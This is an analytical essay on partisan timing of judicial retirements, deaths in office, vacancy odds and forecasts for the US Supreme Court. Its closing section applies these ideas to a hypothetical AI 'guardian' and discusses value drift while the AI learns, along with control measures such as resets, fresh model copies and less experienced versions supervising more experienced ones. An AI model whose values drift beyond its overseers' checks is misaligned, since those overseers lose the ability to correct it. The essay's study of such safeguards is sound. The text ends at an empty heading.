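Chen and Reinhart's percentages may be too high, although they describe them as minimums. After 1975, an average of 0.37 judges from the party out of power retired each month, but the estimated falls before elections are larger than that, ranging from 0.42 to 0.69. Retirements cannot fall below zero, so the benchmark, which is the quarter after the election, must have had far more retirements than usual. Presumably judges had postponed some of these until after the election. The comparison counts each postponed retirement twice, because postponing it lowers the number before the election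 and raises the benchmark.

The result also depends on a few courts. When Chen and Reinhart left out the Fifth, Ninth or District of Columbia Circuit, the rise in retirements after elections was no longer statistically significant. They also give a higher estimate of 76 politically motivated retirements, or 20 per cent of the total, but it adds up only the four-year periods in which judges tended to retire under their own party. Because it leaves out periods with the opposite pattern, including the three just before 2004, this method would produce a positive number even if the variation were random.

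Resignations followed a similar cycle, with an estimated 23 per cent linked to elections. But only about one appeals judge resigned in each four-year cycle, so this amounts to roughly one election-linked resignation every four cycles.

Judges hardly ever say that they time their departures for political reasons. Chen and Reinhart cite a 2012 survey by Stephen Burbank, Jay Plager and Gregory Ablavsky that covered 317 senior judges, 52 judges who had resigned and 41 still in active service. Only three of the 410 said that waiting for a different administration was central to their decision. Some may not have wanted to admit it, since judges are supposed to stay out of politics. Others may have answered honestly, because a judge who retires due to age but waits six months for a new President may think of age as the reason.

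The two studies of timing around elections broadly agree, although each has weaknesses. Chen and Reinhart object that Stolzenberg and Lindgren did not show the underlying figures for the whole election cycle, so readers cannot see whether departures were already rising before the election. The comparison with appointees of the losing party partly answers this objection, because a general rise would have affected them too.

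Earlier research on the lower courts is less consistent, and sources disagree about what one study found. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a study by James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck of the courts of appeals from 1893 to 1991 found significantly more retirements under Presidents of the judge's own party. Chen and Reinhart, however, list it among the studies that found no relationship. They cite three others that found little or no political timing among lower-court judges.

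### Why studies of the Supreme Court disagree

Researchers have studied the Supreme Court the most and agree about it the least. Chabot notes that several researchers, including Christopher Zorn and Steven Van Winkle in 2000 and Albert Yoon in 2006, found no significant link between retirement and the President's party. In 2011, Terri Peretti and Alan Rozzi found that a justice's ideological distance from the President did not significantly predict retirement either.

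One reason for the disagreement is the small number of cases. Marquette University Law School's *Supreme Court Justices Today Are Unlikely to Die with Their Boots On* (2012) counts 103 departures since 1789, of which only 56 were retirements. Those 56 include justices from before 1869, who had no pension. A researcher who uses all of them must assume that politics affected justices in much the same way over two centuries, while one who studies only the modern Court has very few cases.

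Between 1954 and 2018, 23 justices retired, but ill health or other outside pressure forced ten of them out, leaving 13 who had a real choice. If friendly and unfriendly Presidents were in office equally often and politics had no effect, about six or seven of the 13 would have left under a friendly President. At least ten would have to do so before a researcher could rule out chance by the usual 5 per cent standard. Even if justices chose a friendly President two-thirds of the time, a sample of 13 would meet that standard only about a third of the time. A study that finds no significant effect on the modern Court is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

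Including forced retirements makes the effect even harder to detect. Peretti and Rozzi counted every retirement as voluntary, so they treated Thurgood Marshall's departure as a choice. If two-thirds of the 13 free retirements happened under friendly Presidents, but only half of the ten forced ones did, the overall share would be 59 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with only 23 cases.

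Researchers also disagree about how to identify a friendly President. Many use the party of the President who appointed the justice, which puts Souter and Clarence Thomas in the same group. Chabot prefers to compare justices' votes with the positions of Presidents and senators. Stolzenberg and Lindgren defend using party. Among 31 justices who served between 1960 and 2018, they found that party and three ideological scores largely reflected a single underlying factor. That may be true on average, but exceptions matter in a sample of only 13 retirements. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a 2024 study of federal judges by John Deschler and Maya Sen suggests that ideology, as distinct from party, influences decisions to leave active service.

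Chabot instead looked at justices who had already served a long time and then had a chance to retire under an ideologically close President and Senate. Most declined, with nine justices passing up the chance, including Ginsburg, Scalia and Breyer. By 2019 only two of the nine had later retired voluntarily, and Breyer became the third in 2022.

This is consistent with the finding that favourable politics multiplies the yearly odds of retirement by 2.7. Stolzenberg and Lindgren measured whether justices leave more often when politics is favourable, while Chabot measured how many justices with a good opportunity to leave take it. If one in ten justices retired in an unfavourable year and one in four in a favourable year, politics would have a large effect, but three-quarters of justices would still stay in the favourable year.

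Pérez-Liñán and Arana Araya also found limited support for the theory among supreme court judges in the United States and five other presidential systems. Their data ran from 1900 to 2004 and covered both democracies and dictatorships. They emphasise political pressure on judges, especially where legal institutions are weak, and such pressure makes departures hard to interpret. If a hostile government pushes a judge out, the judge leaves under an opponent and looks in the data like one who does not care about the successor.

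### How large the effect is

The evidence shows that some lower-court judges time their departures, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. It does not support a reliable percentage for the Supreme Court.

| Courts and period | Size of effect the evidence supports | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Courts of appeals, after 1975 | Up to about 15 per cent of retirements, and possibly well below that | The benchmark quarter was unusually busy, and a few circuits strongly affect the result |
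| Courts of appeals, before 1976 | No clear political cycle in retirements | Few judges retired each month, so a small effect could go unnoticed |
| All federal courts with life tenure, around 11 changes of party from 1920 to 2016 | About 14 per cent of voluntary departures by the winning party's appointees | It covers only the months when timing is easiest and assumes an even split without politics |
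| Supreme Court, 1789 to 2006 | Odds of retirement about 2.7 times as high in the best political conditions as in the worst | It combines very different periods, and other researchers found no significant effect |
| Supreme Court, 1954 to 2018 | Anything from no effect to a fairly strong one | Only 13 retirements were voluntary |
| Supreme courts in six presidential systems, 1900 to 2004 | Limited support for any effect | Governments sometimes force judges out |

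Even on Chen and Reinhart's own figures, political timing affected only about one appeals court seat a year nationwide. Most lower-court judges seem to leave because of age, pensions or personal circumstances, and those who do wait for political reasons usually seem to wait months rather than years. The effect is much smaller than it would be if judges routinely kept seats within their own party.

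### Withdrawn plans and slow retirements since 2024

After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, three judges appointed by Democrats withdrew their plans to take senior status: James Wynn of the Fourth Circuit and district judges Max Cogburn of North Carolina and Algenon Marbley of Ohio (Washington Times, 2024). Such reversals are useful evidence because each judge had already decided to give up the seat and reversed that decision only after the election changed the political outlook.

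At least two of them may have an innocent explanation. Wynn and Cogburn had both made their departures conditional on a successor, and could say that this condition had not been met. Wynn was waiting for the Senate to confirm his successor. In December, a day after President Biden's nominee for the seat withdrew, he told Biden that he would stay, according to Stabroek News' *US appeals court judge rescinds retirement after Trump’s win*. Cogburn announced his plan in 2022, but Biden never chose a successor, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges have changed their minds about senior status* reports.

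That explanation is incomplete because the incoming President and a Republican Senate could have met the condition within months. A judge who wanted only to avoid leaving the seat empty could have kept the offer open. Withdrawing it makes more sense if the judge also cared who chose the successor.

Republicans took it that way. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had opposed Wynn's proposed successor, accused Wynn of trying to turn judicial retirement into "a partisan game". ABA Journal's *Trump's election sparks fight over judicial retirements, new judgeships* reports that the Article III Project, a conservative group, filed misconduct complaints against all three judges. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, questioned whether judges who reversed their plans after an election could be impartial in later cases.

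Three reversals of announced departures are too few to show how common this behaviour is, but they reveal a gap in the statistics. Studies of departures miss these reversals because the judges stayed in office. Data on announcements would give a better picture of political timing.

The first months of Trump's second term provide evidence against the hypothesis. It predicts that Republican appointees will leave in large numbers when a Republican President starts a term with a Republican Senate, as Trump did. Yet *Conservative Judges Shun Retirement* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg Law report that federal judges were retiring at a historically slow pace. About 70 Republican appointees were eligible to retire or take senior status on 1 June 2025, and few had done so. Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Judges Shun Retirement Under Trump Second Term* adds that at least 22 eligible Republican appointees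 on the courts of appeals had announced no plans to step back.

Former judges told Bloomberg Law that Trump's hostility towards the courts was one consideration. Trump also wanted to replace older, more moderate Republican appointees with younger, more conservative judges. Brookings' *Is Trump jeopardizing an opportunity to remake the judiciary?* points out that replacing a judge with another appointee of the same party can still change a court if the two have different outlooks. A Republican President may therefore no longer replace a moderate Republican appointee with a like-minded judge. A study that classified these judges only by party would count their decision to stay as evidence against strategic retirement, even if some stayed because of who would replace them.

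## Death in office as an unplanned vacancy

A judge who keeps declining to retire may eventually die on the bench, leaving a vacancy on a date nobody chose. People often call such a vacancy random, which here means that nobody can foresee the date and that the date doesn't depend on who holds power. Some dates are still more likely than others, since a judge of 85 is much more likely to die within a year than a judge of 55.

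If deaths were random in this sense, they would not systematically favour either party. A party that held the White House for half the years in which elderly judges were serving could expect to fill about half the seats left vacant by their deaths. Real deaths in office are only roughly random, because judges decide how long to stay and risk dying before they retire.

### How often justices die in office

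According to Marquette University Law School, 38 of the 57 justices appointed before 1900, or two-thirds, died in office. A count by name gives the same result. Good Authority's *Why are the deaths of sitting Supreme Court justices so rare?* puts the share of vacancies before 1900 caused by death at nearly 70 per cent, but the Congressional Research Service's count is 30 out of 51, or 59 per cent. The higher figure probably mixes up vacancies before 1900 with justices appointed before 1900, several of whom died later, including John Marshall Harlan in 1911.

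Marquette's figures wrongly imply that only seven of the 46 justices who joined the Court after 1900 and had left by 2012 died in office. The true number is 11 (24 per cent), made up of Horace Lurton, Joseph Lamar and Edward Sanford before 1937 and eight more from 1937 onwards. Adding the 38 earlier deaths gives 49, which matches Stolzenberg and Lindgren's figure, quoted by Campbell, that 44.5 per cent of all justices up to 2006 had died in office. Two more have died in office since, making 51, three more than the Congressional Research Service counts.

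Only three US Supreme Court justices have died in office since Robert Jackson in October 1954. They were William Rehnquist on 3 September 2005, Antonin Scalia on 13 February 2016 and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on 18 September 2020. Almost 51 years passed between Jackson's death and Rehnquist's. A serving justice's average annual chance of dying in office was 2.6 per cent from 1789 to 2006, but it has been below 0.5 per cent since Jackson's death.

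Early justices died younger. Of the first 38 to die in office, 17 were under 70 and four were under 60. Pension rules also kept sick justices in their seats. Ward Hunt had a stroke in January 1879 that left him unable to speak, but at 68, with six years of service, he did not qualify for a pension. He stayed three more years, until Congress passed a special law that let him retire with a pension.

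Modern justices who reach old age also tend to live longer than other people. Chilton, Epps and colleagues calculated death rates for all federal judges in *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*. Between the ages of 55 and 75, judges in every decade died at about the same rate as average Americans in 2017, even though most of the judges lived when life expectancy was lower. Between about 80 and 95, they were noticeably less likely to die than average Americans.

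### Why deaths are not independent of politics

A judge who wants a like-minded successor can leave under a friendly President but has to wait under a hostile one. Some will die while waiting. Deaths in office should therefore be more common under hostile Presidents, even though the President has no effect on judges' health.

The long historical record fits this explanation. Stolzenberg and Lindgren, as quoted in MercatorNet, found that a justice's odds of dying in office were about three times as high when the President was not from the appointing President's party. If justices had spent equal time under Presidents of the appointing party and of the other party, an average annual death rate of 2.6 per cent would mean about 1.3 per cent under the former and 3.9 per cent under the latter. Three-quarters of deaths would then have let the other party fill the seat, instead of the half expected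 by chance.

The ten deaths between 1937 and 2020 are too few to settle the matter. Chilton and colleagues judged justices' leanings by their votes and found that six of the ten (60 per cent) died under a President who shared those leanings, almost the same as the 59 per cent they found for retirements. But if justices are classified by the party of the President who appointed them, six of the ten died under the other party. The two measures differ for justices such as Benjamin Cardozo, a liberal appointed by the Republican Herbert Hoover, who died in 1938 under the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt.

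Some judges have died while waiting for a better time to retire. Justice Nathan Clifford, a Democrat, had a disabling stroke in 1880 and could no longer take part in the Court's deliberations. He stayed on, hoping a Democrat would win that year's election. The Republican James Garfield won instead, and Clifford died in office in July 1881. Another Republican, Chester Arthur, chose his successor. Ginsburg also tried to outlast a hostile President but died before he left office.

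Sandra Ikuta, a judge on the Ninth Circuit, took a similar risk and succeeded. According to the Bloomberg Government opinion article *Right-Leaning Judges Should Learn From RBG, Ikuta and Retire Now*, she was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer while Joe Biden was President. She waited until Donald Trump returned to office to submit her retirement letter, and Trump nominated a conservative to succeed her. She died in December 2025. If she had died in office during Biden's term, he could have nominated her successor.

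Other judges die in office because they saw little to lose by staying on under a friendly President. In either case the judge chooses to risk dying in office, and chance determines only whether and when that happens.

### Scalia's seat in 2016

Scalia was 79 when he died unexpectedly at a ranch in Texas. He was one of the Court's leading conservatives. Barack Obama was President, Republicans controlled the Senate, and the next presidential election was almost nine months away. Within hours, Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, said that the seat should stay empty until the country had a new President.

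On 16 March Obama nominated Merrick Garland, the chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington. The Senate Judiciary Committee never held a hearing on him and the Senate never voted. His nomination expired on 3 January 2017, after Trump had won the election.

Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch on 31 January. Democrats filibustered the nomination, and ending a filibuster then took 60 votes. On 6 April Republicans changed the Senate's practice so that a simple majority could end debate on a Supreme Court nominee, and the next day the Senate confirmed Gorsuch by 54 votes to 45. He took his seat on 10 April, 422 days after Scalia's death.

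A retiring justice can stay until a successor is ready, but Scalia's death left the Court with eight members and the possibility of ties. In January 2016, before he died, the justices heard *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*, a challenge to the fees that public-sector unions charged non-members. In March they split 4–4, which left the fees in place. In 2018, with Gorsuch in the majority, the Court ruled 5–4 in another case that such fees were unconstitutional.

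Cameron and Kastellec (2025) track the Court's median justice in *The Supreme Court* using scores based on votes. Scalia's death moved the median to the left for as long as his seat was empty, and Garland's confirmation would have moved it much further left. Gorsuch's arrival returned the median to a solidly conservative position.

### Ginsburg's seat in 2020

Ginsburg died at 87, 46 days before the 2020 election. A few days earlier she had dictated a statement to her granddaughter. In it, according to *A Bolt of Lightning*, she said that her "most fervent wish" was not to be replaced until a new President took office.

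Trump announced the nomination of Amy Coney Barrett on 26 September, and hearings began on 12 October. The Senate confirmed her by 52 votes to 48 on 26 October, 38 days after Ginsburg's death. Deseret News (2026) notes that this was eight days before the election. Susan Collins was the only Republican to vote against her.

McConnell argued that the two cases differed because the President and the Senate majority belonged to different parties in 2016 and to the same party in 2020. The Constitution allowed both decisions, since it sets no deadline for the Senate to act. But the Senate refused to fill a seat that opened 269 days before the 2016 election and rushed to fill one that opened 46 days before the 2020 election.

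If the Senate had acted as fast in 2016 as it did in 2020, Scalia's successor would have been in place by 22 March 2016. Joe Biden could have filled Ginsburg's seat if the Senate had waited as it did in 2016. Either choice would probably have changed the law on abortion. In 2022 five justices, including Gorsuch and Barrett, voted to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. With one vote fewer, there would have been no majority to overturn it.

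Cameron and Kastellec describe the events of 2016 as "brute luck", but they also credit careful preparation and the "ruthless exploitation of opportunity" by McConnell, conservative lawyers and White House staff. The timing of Scalia's and Ginsburg's deaths was a matter of chance, but politicians chose to keep Scalia's seat empty for over a year and to fill Ginsburg's in less than six weeks.

Senators may soon face the same choice. Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027, and *What's next for Trump, Supreme Court after blue wave* reports that any vacancy in the rest of Trump's term will remind them of Garland. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said there was zero chance of confirming a "worthy successor" to Samuel Alito or Clarence Thomas in that time. At average death rates for men of their ages, there is about a 16 per cent chance that at least one of them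 will die within two years.

### The arithmetic of luck

Even if politicians always filled vacancies promptly, some Presidents would get many more than others. Suppose vacancies arrive at random at an average rate of one every two years, so that a four-year presidency gets two on average. The number of vacancies then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events happen in a given time when their average rate is constant. The probability of exactly *k* vacancies is

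*P*(*k*) = 2^*k* × *e*^(−2) / *k*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, with 0! equal to 1. The probability of no vacancies is *e*^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. One vacancy and two vacancies each have a probability of 27.1 per cent, and three have a probability of 18.0 per cent. That leaves 14.3 per cent for four or more. About one presidency in seven would therefore get no vacancies, and about one in seven would get at least four.

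William Howard Taft was very lucky by this standard. Between 1909 and 1913 four justices died and another retired because of illness, which gave him five vacancies. The probability of five or more in a single term is 5.3 per cent. He made six appointments in all, because he also promoted a sitting justice to Chief Justice and then filled that justice's old seat. Jimmy Carter had no vacancies between 1977 and 1981, which was unlucky but not extraordinary.

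Trump was less lucky with Supreme Court vacancies in his first term than his three appointments suggest. Northeastern University's *With potential retirements looming, Trump eyes lasting imprint on Supreme Court* contrasts those three with the one or occasionally two that most Presidents make in a term. But only two of the vacancies opened while he was President, which is the average in this example. He filled the third because the Senate had kept it from Obama, who had one vacancy in his second term and made no appointment. Anthony Kennedy may also have timed his retirement to suit the Republicans, in which case Ginsburg's death was the only vacancy that arose by luck during Trump's term.

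Richard Nixon was the last President to appoint four justices, according to KSL's *For aging Supreme Court justices, the politics of retirement looms large*, but one of them took Earl Warren's seat, which senators had stopped Lyndon Johnson from filling in 1968.

The rate of one vacancy every two years is close to the average from 1937 to 2020. Chilton and colleagues count 39 appointments in the 21 presidential terms of that period. Vacancies have been rarer in recent decades. Joyner, in *The Rarity of Supreme Court Retirements*, counts 11 retirements and three deaths after December 1975, and Stephen Breyer's retirement in 2022 makes 15 vacancies in 51 years. They may become rarer still. Campbell quotes the actuary David Fishbaum's projection that Presidents will appoint only 25 justices in the next century, because the average justice will serve 35 years. The table applies the Poisson formula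 to each rate.

| Rate of vacancies | Average per four-year term | Chance of none | Chance of three or more | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 2.0 | 13.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| Average for 1937 to 2020 | 1.86 | 15.6% | 28.5% | 11.8% |
| Average since December 1975 | 1.18 | 30.8% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Fishbaum's projection | 1.0 | 36.8% | 8.0% | 1.9% |

As vacancies become rarer, the number of seats each President fills depends more on luck. With an average of two vacancies per term, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, is about 1.4, or 71 per cent of the average. With an average of one, it equals the average. More than a third of Presidents would then fill no seats in a four-year term, and each appointment would last for decades.

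The formula fits the past reasonably well. At the average rate for 1937 to 2020, about 3.3 of the 21 terms should have had no vacancies, and three did: Carter's term, Bill Clinton's second and George W. Bush's first. This does not show that judges leave at random, because most vacancies in this period were retirements, and 21 terms are too few to reveal a moderate amount of strategic timing.

### Simulations of the Court's future

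Researchers have used simulations to estimate how retirements, deaths and elections will together shape the Court. They set rules for when justices leave and who replaces them, draw the uncertain events at random, and run the simulation many times.

*How Long is a Republican-Nominated Majority on the Supreme Court Likely to Persist?* (Ayres and Kandula, 2022) simulates the next 50 years of the Court 10,000 times. In its model, every new justice is 50, and no justice retires before serving 18 years or reaching 78, whichever comes first. After that, a justice retires as soon as the President is from the party that appointed them. Justices can also die at any time, at the same rates as ordinary Americans their age.

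Ayres and Kandula's simulations gave the Republican majority a 65 per cent chance of lasting more than 50 years, even if each party was equally likely to win every presidential election. If Democrats had a 70 per cent chance of winning each election, the majority was still more likely than not to last over 25 years. This is because a party in the majority needs to win only occasionally for its older justices to hand over their seats. When Ayres and Kandula assumed instead that Ginsburg had retired in 2013 and Obama had replaced her with a 50-year-old, the 65 per cent fell to about 54 per cent and the 25 years fell to ten.

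These estimates are probably too high. Ayres and Kandula acknowledge that less strategic justices would make the majority less durable. Under their rule, Thomas, Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts should all have retired as soon as Trump returned to office in January 2025, because each had served more than 18 years, but none had done so by December 2026. The assumptions also leave out the Senate, which can stop a President from filling a seat.

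Charles Cameron and Jonathan Kastellec reached a more moderate result. ABA Journal's *Profs' simulations predict conservatives will control Supreme Court* reports that they simulated 1,000 possible Courts and found that conservatives would probably keep control through the 2040s. The median justice became equally likely to be liberal or conservative only in the 2050s. After Trump won again in 2024, they wrote that his two victories had probably locked in a conservative Court for "many decades", according to Princeton University. An online version of their model, the *MSC Simulator*, also includes control of the Senate. Users can assume that a hostile Senate never confirms anyone, or turn off strategic retirement so that justices leave only because of death or age.

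Chilton and his colleagues separately forecast that the conservative majority would last at least four more decades unless lawmakers changed the system, according to Truthout's *Study*. The three forecasts differ in detail but share a weakness, because each depends on guesses about elections and retirements far into the future.

A 2011 model by Michael Bailey and Albert Yoon seems to conflict with the later forecasts. According to Chilton and colleagues, its main finding is that strategic retirement has little effect on how closely the Court follows elections, because for every liberal who leaves early for political reasons, a conservative on average does the same. The results may be compatible, because Bailey and Yoon asked how the Court responds to elections in general, while the later forecasts start with one side ahead 6–3. That side keeps its majority if both sides hold on to their seats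 equally well.

### Whether chance checks partisan timing

Some of the seats that strategic judges try to keep for their own side change hands when those judges die. This suggests an argument in favour of unplanned vacancies:

1. Judges who can choose when to leave tend to wait for a President who will appoint someone like them.
2. If they all succeeded, no seat would ever change sides, and elections would stop affecting the balance of the Court.
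3. Death and sudden illness remove judges on both sides at times they did not choose.
4. Some of these vacancies open while the other side is in power, and it can fill them.
5. Unplanned vacancies therefore stop either side from keeping its seats for ever.

The first premise is too strong for the lower courts, where only a minority of judges seem to time their departures. It fits the recent Supreme Court better. According to The Nation (2026), no justice has voluntarily left in more than three decades knowing that a President of the opposing party would almost certainly choose the successor. This is true only if a justice's side is judged by their views rather than by the party of the President who appointed them, since David Souter and John Paul Stevens were Republican appointees who retired under Obama.

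The third premise is true, but deaths in office are now so rare that they have little effect. At the rate since 1954, the chance that a justice will die in office during a four-year presidency is only about 15 per cent. Counting retirements forced by illness raises the chance of at least one unplanned vacancy to about 50 per cent, although a sick justice can sometimes wait for a better time to retire.

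The fourth premise depends on the Senate. Eight seats have become vacant since Breyer joined the Court in 1994, and only Ginsburg's passed from one ideological wing to the other. Scalia's would have too if the Senate had confirmed Garland. By chance, each party had one opportunity to take a seat from the other, but only the Republicans were able to use theirs.

Strategic waiting makes the check somewhat stronger. Judges who stay on to outlast a hostile President are more likely to die under one, so their seats go to the other side more often than they would by chance. The risk of death also encourages healthy judges to leave, as Bustos and Jacobi's model predicts.

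Unplanned vacancies make it unlikely that one side will keep every seat forever, but they can take generations to change a majority. In Ayres and Kandula's model, which included deaths, the Republican majority still usually lasted more than 50 years.

### The objection that chance is arbitrary

Critics reply that deaths distribute power arbitrarily. Chilton and colleagues quote the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky's complaint that a President's influence depends on "the fortuity of when vacancies occur". They also cite James DiTullio and John Schochet, who argue that this is unfair mainly to voters. People who elected Carter in 1976 had no influence on the Supreme Court's membership because he made no appointments to it, while those who elected Trump in 2016 helped to choose a third of its members.

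Luck does not reliably even out over time. Republicans held the White House for 62 per cent of the years from 1969 to 2021 (32 of 52) but made 79 per cent of the appointments (15 of 19). If each appointment had gone to a party at random, with odds proportional to its years in the White House, Republicans would have made 15 or more about 9 per cent of the time. Chance alone could have produced the imbalance, though strategy and the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland also contributed.

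One defence is that a lottery can be fair even when its results are unequal, because everyone has the same chance beforehand. But this works only if nobody can interfere with the draw or its result. Judges interfere when they retire early or hold on through illness, and senators do when they refuse to consider a nominee. The stakes are also very high, because justices appointed since 1990 who had left by 2020 served an average of 26.3 years.

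Fixed terms could provide the same check while depending less on luck. Under the most common proposal, justices would serve staggered terms of 18 years, and each President would make two appointments in each four-year term. Chilton and colleagues simulated how such plans would have worked if Congress had adopted them at various dates between 1937 and 1970. They counted the Court as extremely imbalanced when one party had appointed at least three-quarters of the justices. The real Court was extremely imbalanced for 60 per cent of the period after 1937, and the plans would have cut that share by almost half.

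More regular turnover also has drawbacks. About 60 per cent of new justices in these simulations would have joined a Court split 5–4 by party, so many confirmations could have decided which side had the majority. Vanderbilt University's *Supreme Court term limits could lead to constitutional whiplash* (2019) describes a simulation by Christopher Sundby and Suzanna Sherry in which the Court could have overturned and reinstated *Roe v. Wade* up to three times under 18-year terms. According to Chilton and colleagues, that result depends largely on whether justices care more about the views of the President who appointed them than about precedent.

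Fixed terms would not end unplanned vacancies, because some justices would die before their terms ended. Under some proposals, 11 per cent of the appointments to fill such gaps would come in the last year of a presidential term while the other party controlled the Senate, as Garland's nomination did. The useful feature of a death in office is that the judge does not choose the date, and a calendar or a lottery could achieve the same thing.

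## Whether an AI model ages or dies

Every judge who doesn't leave office first eventually dies or becomes too ill to serve. A model has no body, so an AI guardian seems to be exempt from both, but "ageing" covers two problems and a model avoids only one.

An office-holder declines when they do the work worse than before, as a judge with dementia does. They lose fit when the law, the language or the technology changes around them, even if they are as able as ever. Judges can suffer from both. A model with fixed weights does not decline, but it does lose its fit with the world. The obvious remedy is to change the weights, which creates a different model version.

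### Mental decline on the Supreme Court

The historian David Garrow's "Mental Decrepitude on the U.S. Supreme Court" (University of Chicago Law Review, 2000) collects cases of justices who stayed on after their minds had begun to fail. Reason's *Supreme Court Senility* retells some of them. Near the end of his time on the Court, Joseph McKenna wrote an opinion that decided a case the opposite way from how every justice, including him, had voted. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, who recorded this, also stayed too long. In 1930 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote to Felix Frankfurter that Taft "had really lost his grip".

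Colleagues can catch a confused opinion before the Court issues it, but a confused vote still counts. Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 decision that upheld Georgia's sodomy law, and Reason describes him as incapacitated at the time. A healthy Powell might have voted the same way, so it is hard to prove that his condition changed the result. Garrow was looking for bad cases, so his history shows that life tenure can keep a failing judge in office, but not how often it does.

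Other judges can do little about a colleague they believe is failing. Kimberly Moore, chief judge of the Federal Circuit, suspended Judge Pauline Newman over alleged physical and cognitive impairment, which Newman denies. Newman was 97 when a federal district court rejected her challenge to the suspension, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. A suspended judge cannot hear cases but remains in office, so the suspension creates no vacancy.

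### Mandatory retirement in state courts

Many US states avoid such disputes by setting an age limit for judges. Seventeen states had one in 1947, and 14 more adopted one by 1994, set at 70, 72 or 75. Ash and MacLeod (2022), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of U.S. State Supreme Courts*, used these 14 reforms to study how an age limit affects a court.

They measured a court's performance by how often later judges cited its opinions with approval. Their data cover 1,558 judges and about 405,000 signed lead opinions from 1947 to 1994, with citations up to 2012. They then compared each court before and after its state's reform with courts in other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is

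log(citations) = court + year + *ρ* × rule + other factors

Here "court" stands for everything about a court that stays the same over time, and "year" for national trends. "Rule" is 0 in the eight years before a state adopts an age limit and 1 in the eight years after. The number *ρ* measures the effect of the reform. Suppose citations to a court rise by 35 per cent after its state adopts a limit, while citations to courts elsewhere rise by 8 per cent. The estimated effect is then 25 per cent, because 1.35 divided by 1.08 is 1.25.

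The actual effect was about that size. Age limits lowered the age of working judges by two to four years and raised positive citations by about 25 to 30 per cent. Courts published more opinions, and later judges cited each opinion more often. The result was similar when Ash and MacLeod counted only citations from other states, where judges are free to ignore the decision.

Individual decline explains only part of the improvement. Older judges did attract fewer citations, but lowering the average age by a few years would have produced a much smaller gain. Some of the best retired judges came back as visiting judges with a lighter caseload, so the courts lost less talent than they would have if every retired judge had left for good. The younger judges already on the court also became more productive after the reform, and Ash and MacLeod infer that older colleagues had been slowing them down.

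The study relies on citations, which measure how useful later judges found an opinion, not whether it was right. States also chose when to adopt an age limit, and some may have done so as part of wider court reforms. Ash and MacLeod checked for different trends before the age limits and report evidence against them, but the study covers only 14 reforms. Still, it is better evidence than a list of famous cases, because it counts the capable older judges whom the rules removed as well as the failing ones.

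### Why fixed weights do not decline

A model with fixed weights does not age as a judge does. Given the same input, settings and software, it produces the same probabilities for each possible next word on its first day and a thousand years later. Operators often have the software pick among likely words at random, so answers can vary, but they do not get worse with time.

The weights could still suffer damage in storage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain why this is a minor problem. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one per cent chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is

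3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. With five copies it is about one in 100,000. If engineers regularly compare the copies and repair any that differ, errors have no time to build up. More sophisticated codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

The same method protects a computation. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman calculate that the extra hardware needed grows slowly compared with the length of the computation, so even an extremely long computation is manageable.

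The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which is not true when an earthquake destroys a data centre. An AI guardian's operators can address this by keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. In principle, they could protect the guardian from both gradual damage and sudden accidents for as long as somebody maintains the copies.

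A guardian's operators could also reset it. If they doubt its judgement after years of work, they can start the original version again and put the same question to it, which no court can do with a judge. A reset removes everything the guardian has learned since it started, including any bad habits.

### Drift in a guardian that learns

A guardian that never learned anything would soon be useless, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that an AI system's values would stay the same if it kept learning. Error correction lets a computer store data and run programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change a model in ways nobody predicted.

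Whether an AI guardian's values would change as it learns depends largely on how it holds them. If engineers could keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn new facts without its goals changing. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences sometimes change them. If a future AI's values are spread out in the same way, learning could change them too.

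Goals can also change because the concepts that define them change. Suppose a constitution protects "the press", and the guardian has to decide whether that includes people who post videos from home. What it learns about modern media will affect what it thinks it is protecting, even if it remains just as committed to the press.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original model and tell them only what they need to know to judge the case. The copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then discuss the answer. For routine work, versions with less experience could supervise those with more and stop them from doing anything catastrophic. A majority vote among many copies would cancel out random drift, but it would not help if the same mistaken argument persuaded every copy.

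These precautions require some way to tell drift from learning. The report offers three signs of drift:

1. The experienced version contradicts a value that the original expressed clearly.
2. The original hears an accurate summary of the experienced version's reasoning and is confident that it has broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
3. The experienced version's conclusions depend on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

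The second sign can mislead, since the original may object only because it knows less. Suppose the original learned about police searches before people carried phones that record their movements. It might think a ruling that protects phone records has no basis in the constitution, while a better-informed version might see the same ruling as the only way to preserve an old constitutional protection. A fuller briefing might change the original's mind, but then whoever writes the briefing can influence the result.

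An institution that feared drift enough could avoid it by keeping its AI systems away from troubling arguments, or even by halting philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this an extreme option and do not recommend it. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they cannot rule out every possible source. They are much more confident that information can survive intact.

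### How a frozen guardian loses touch

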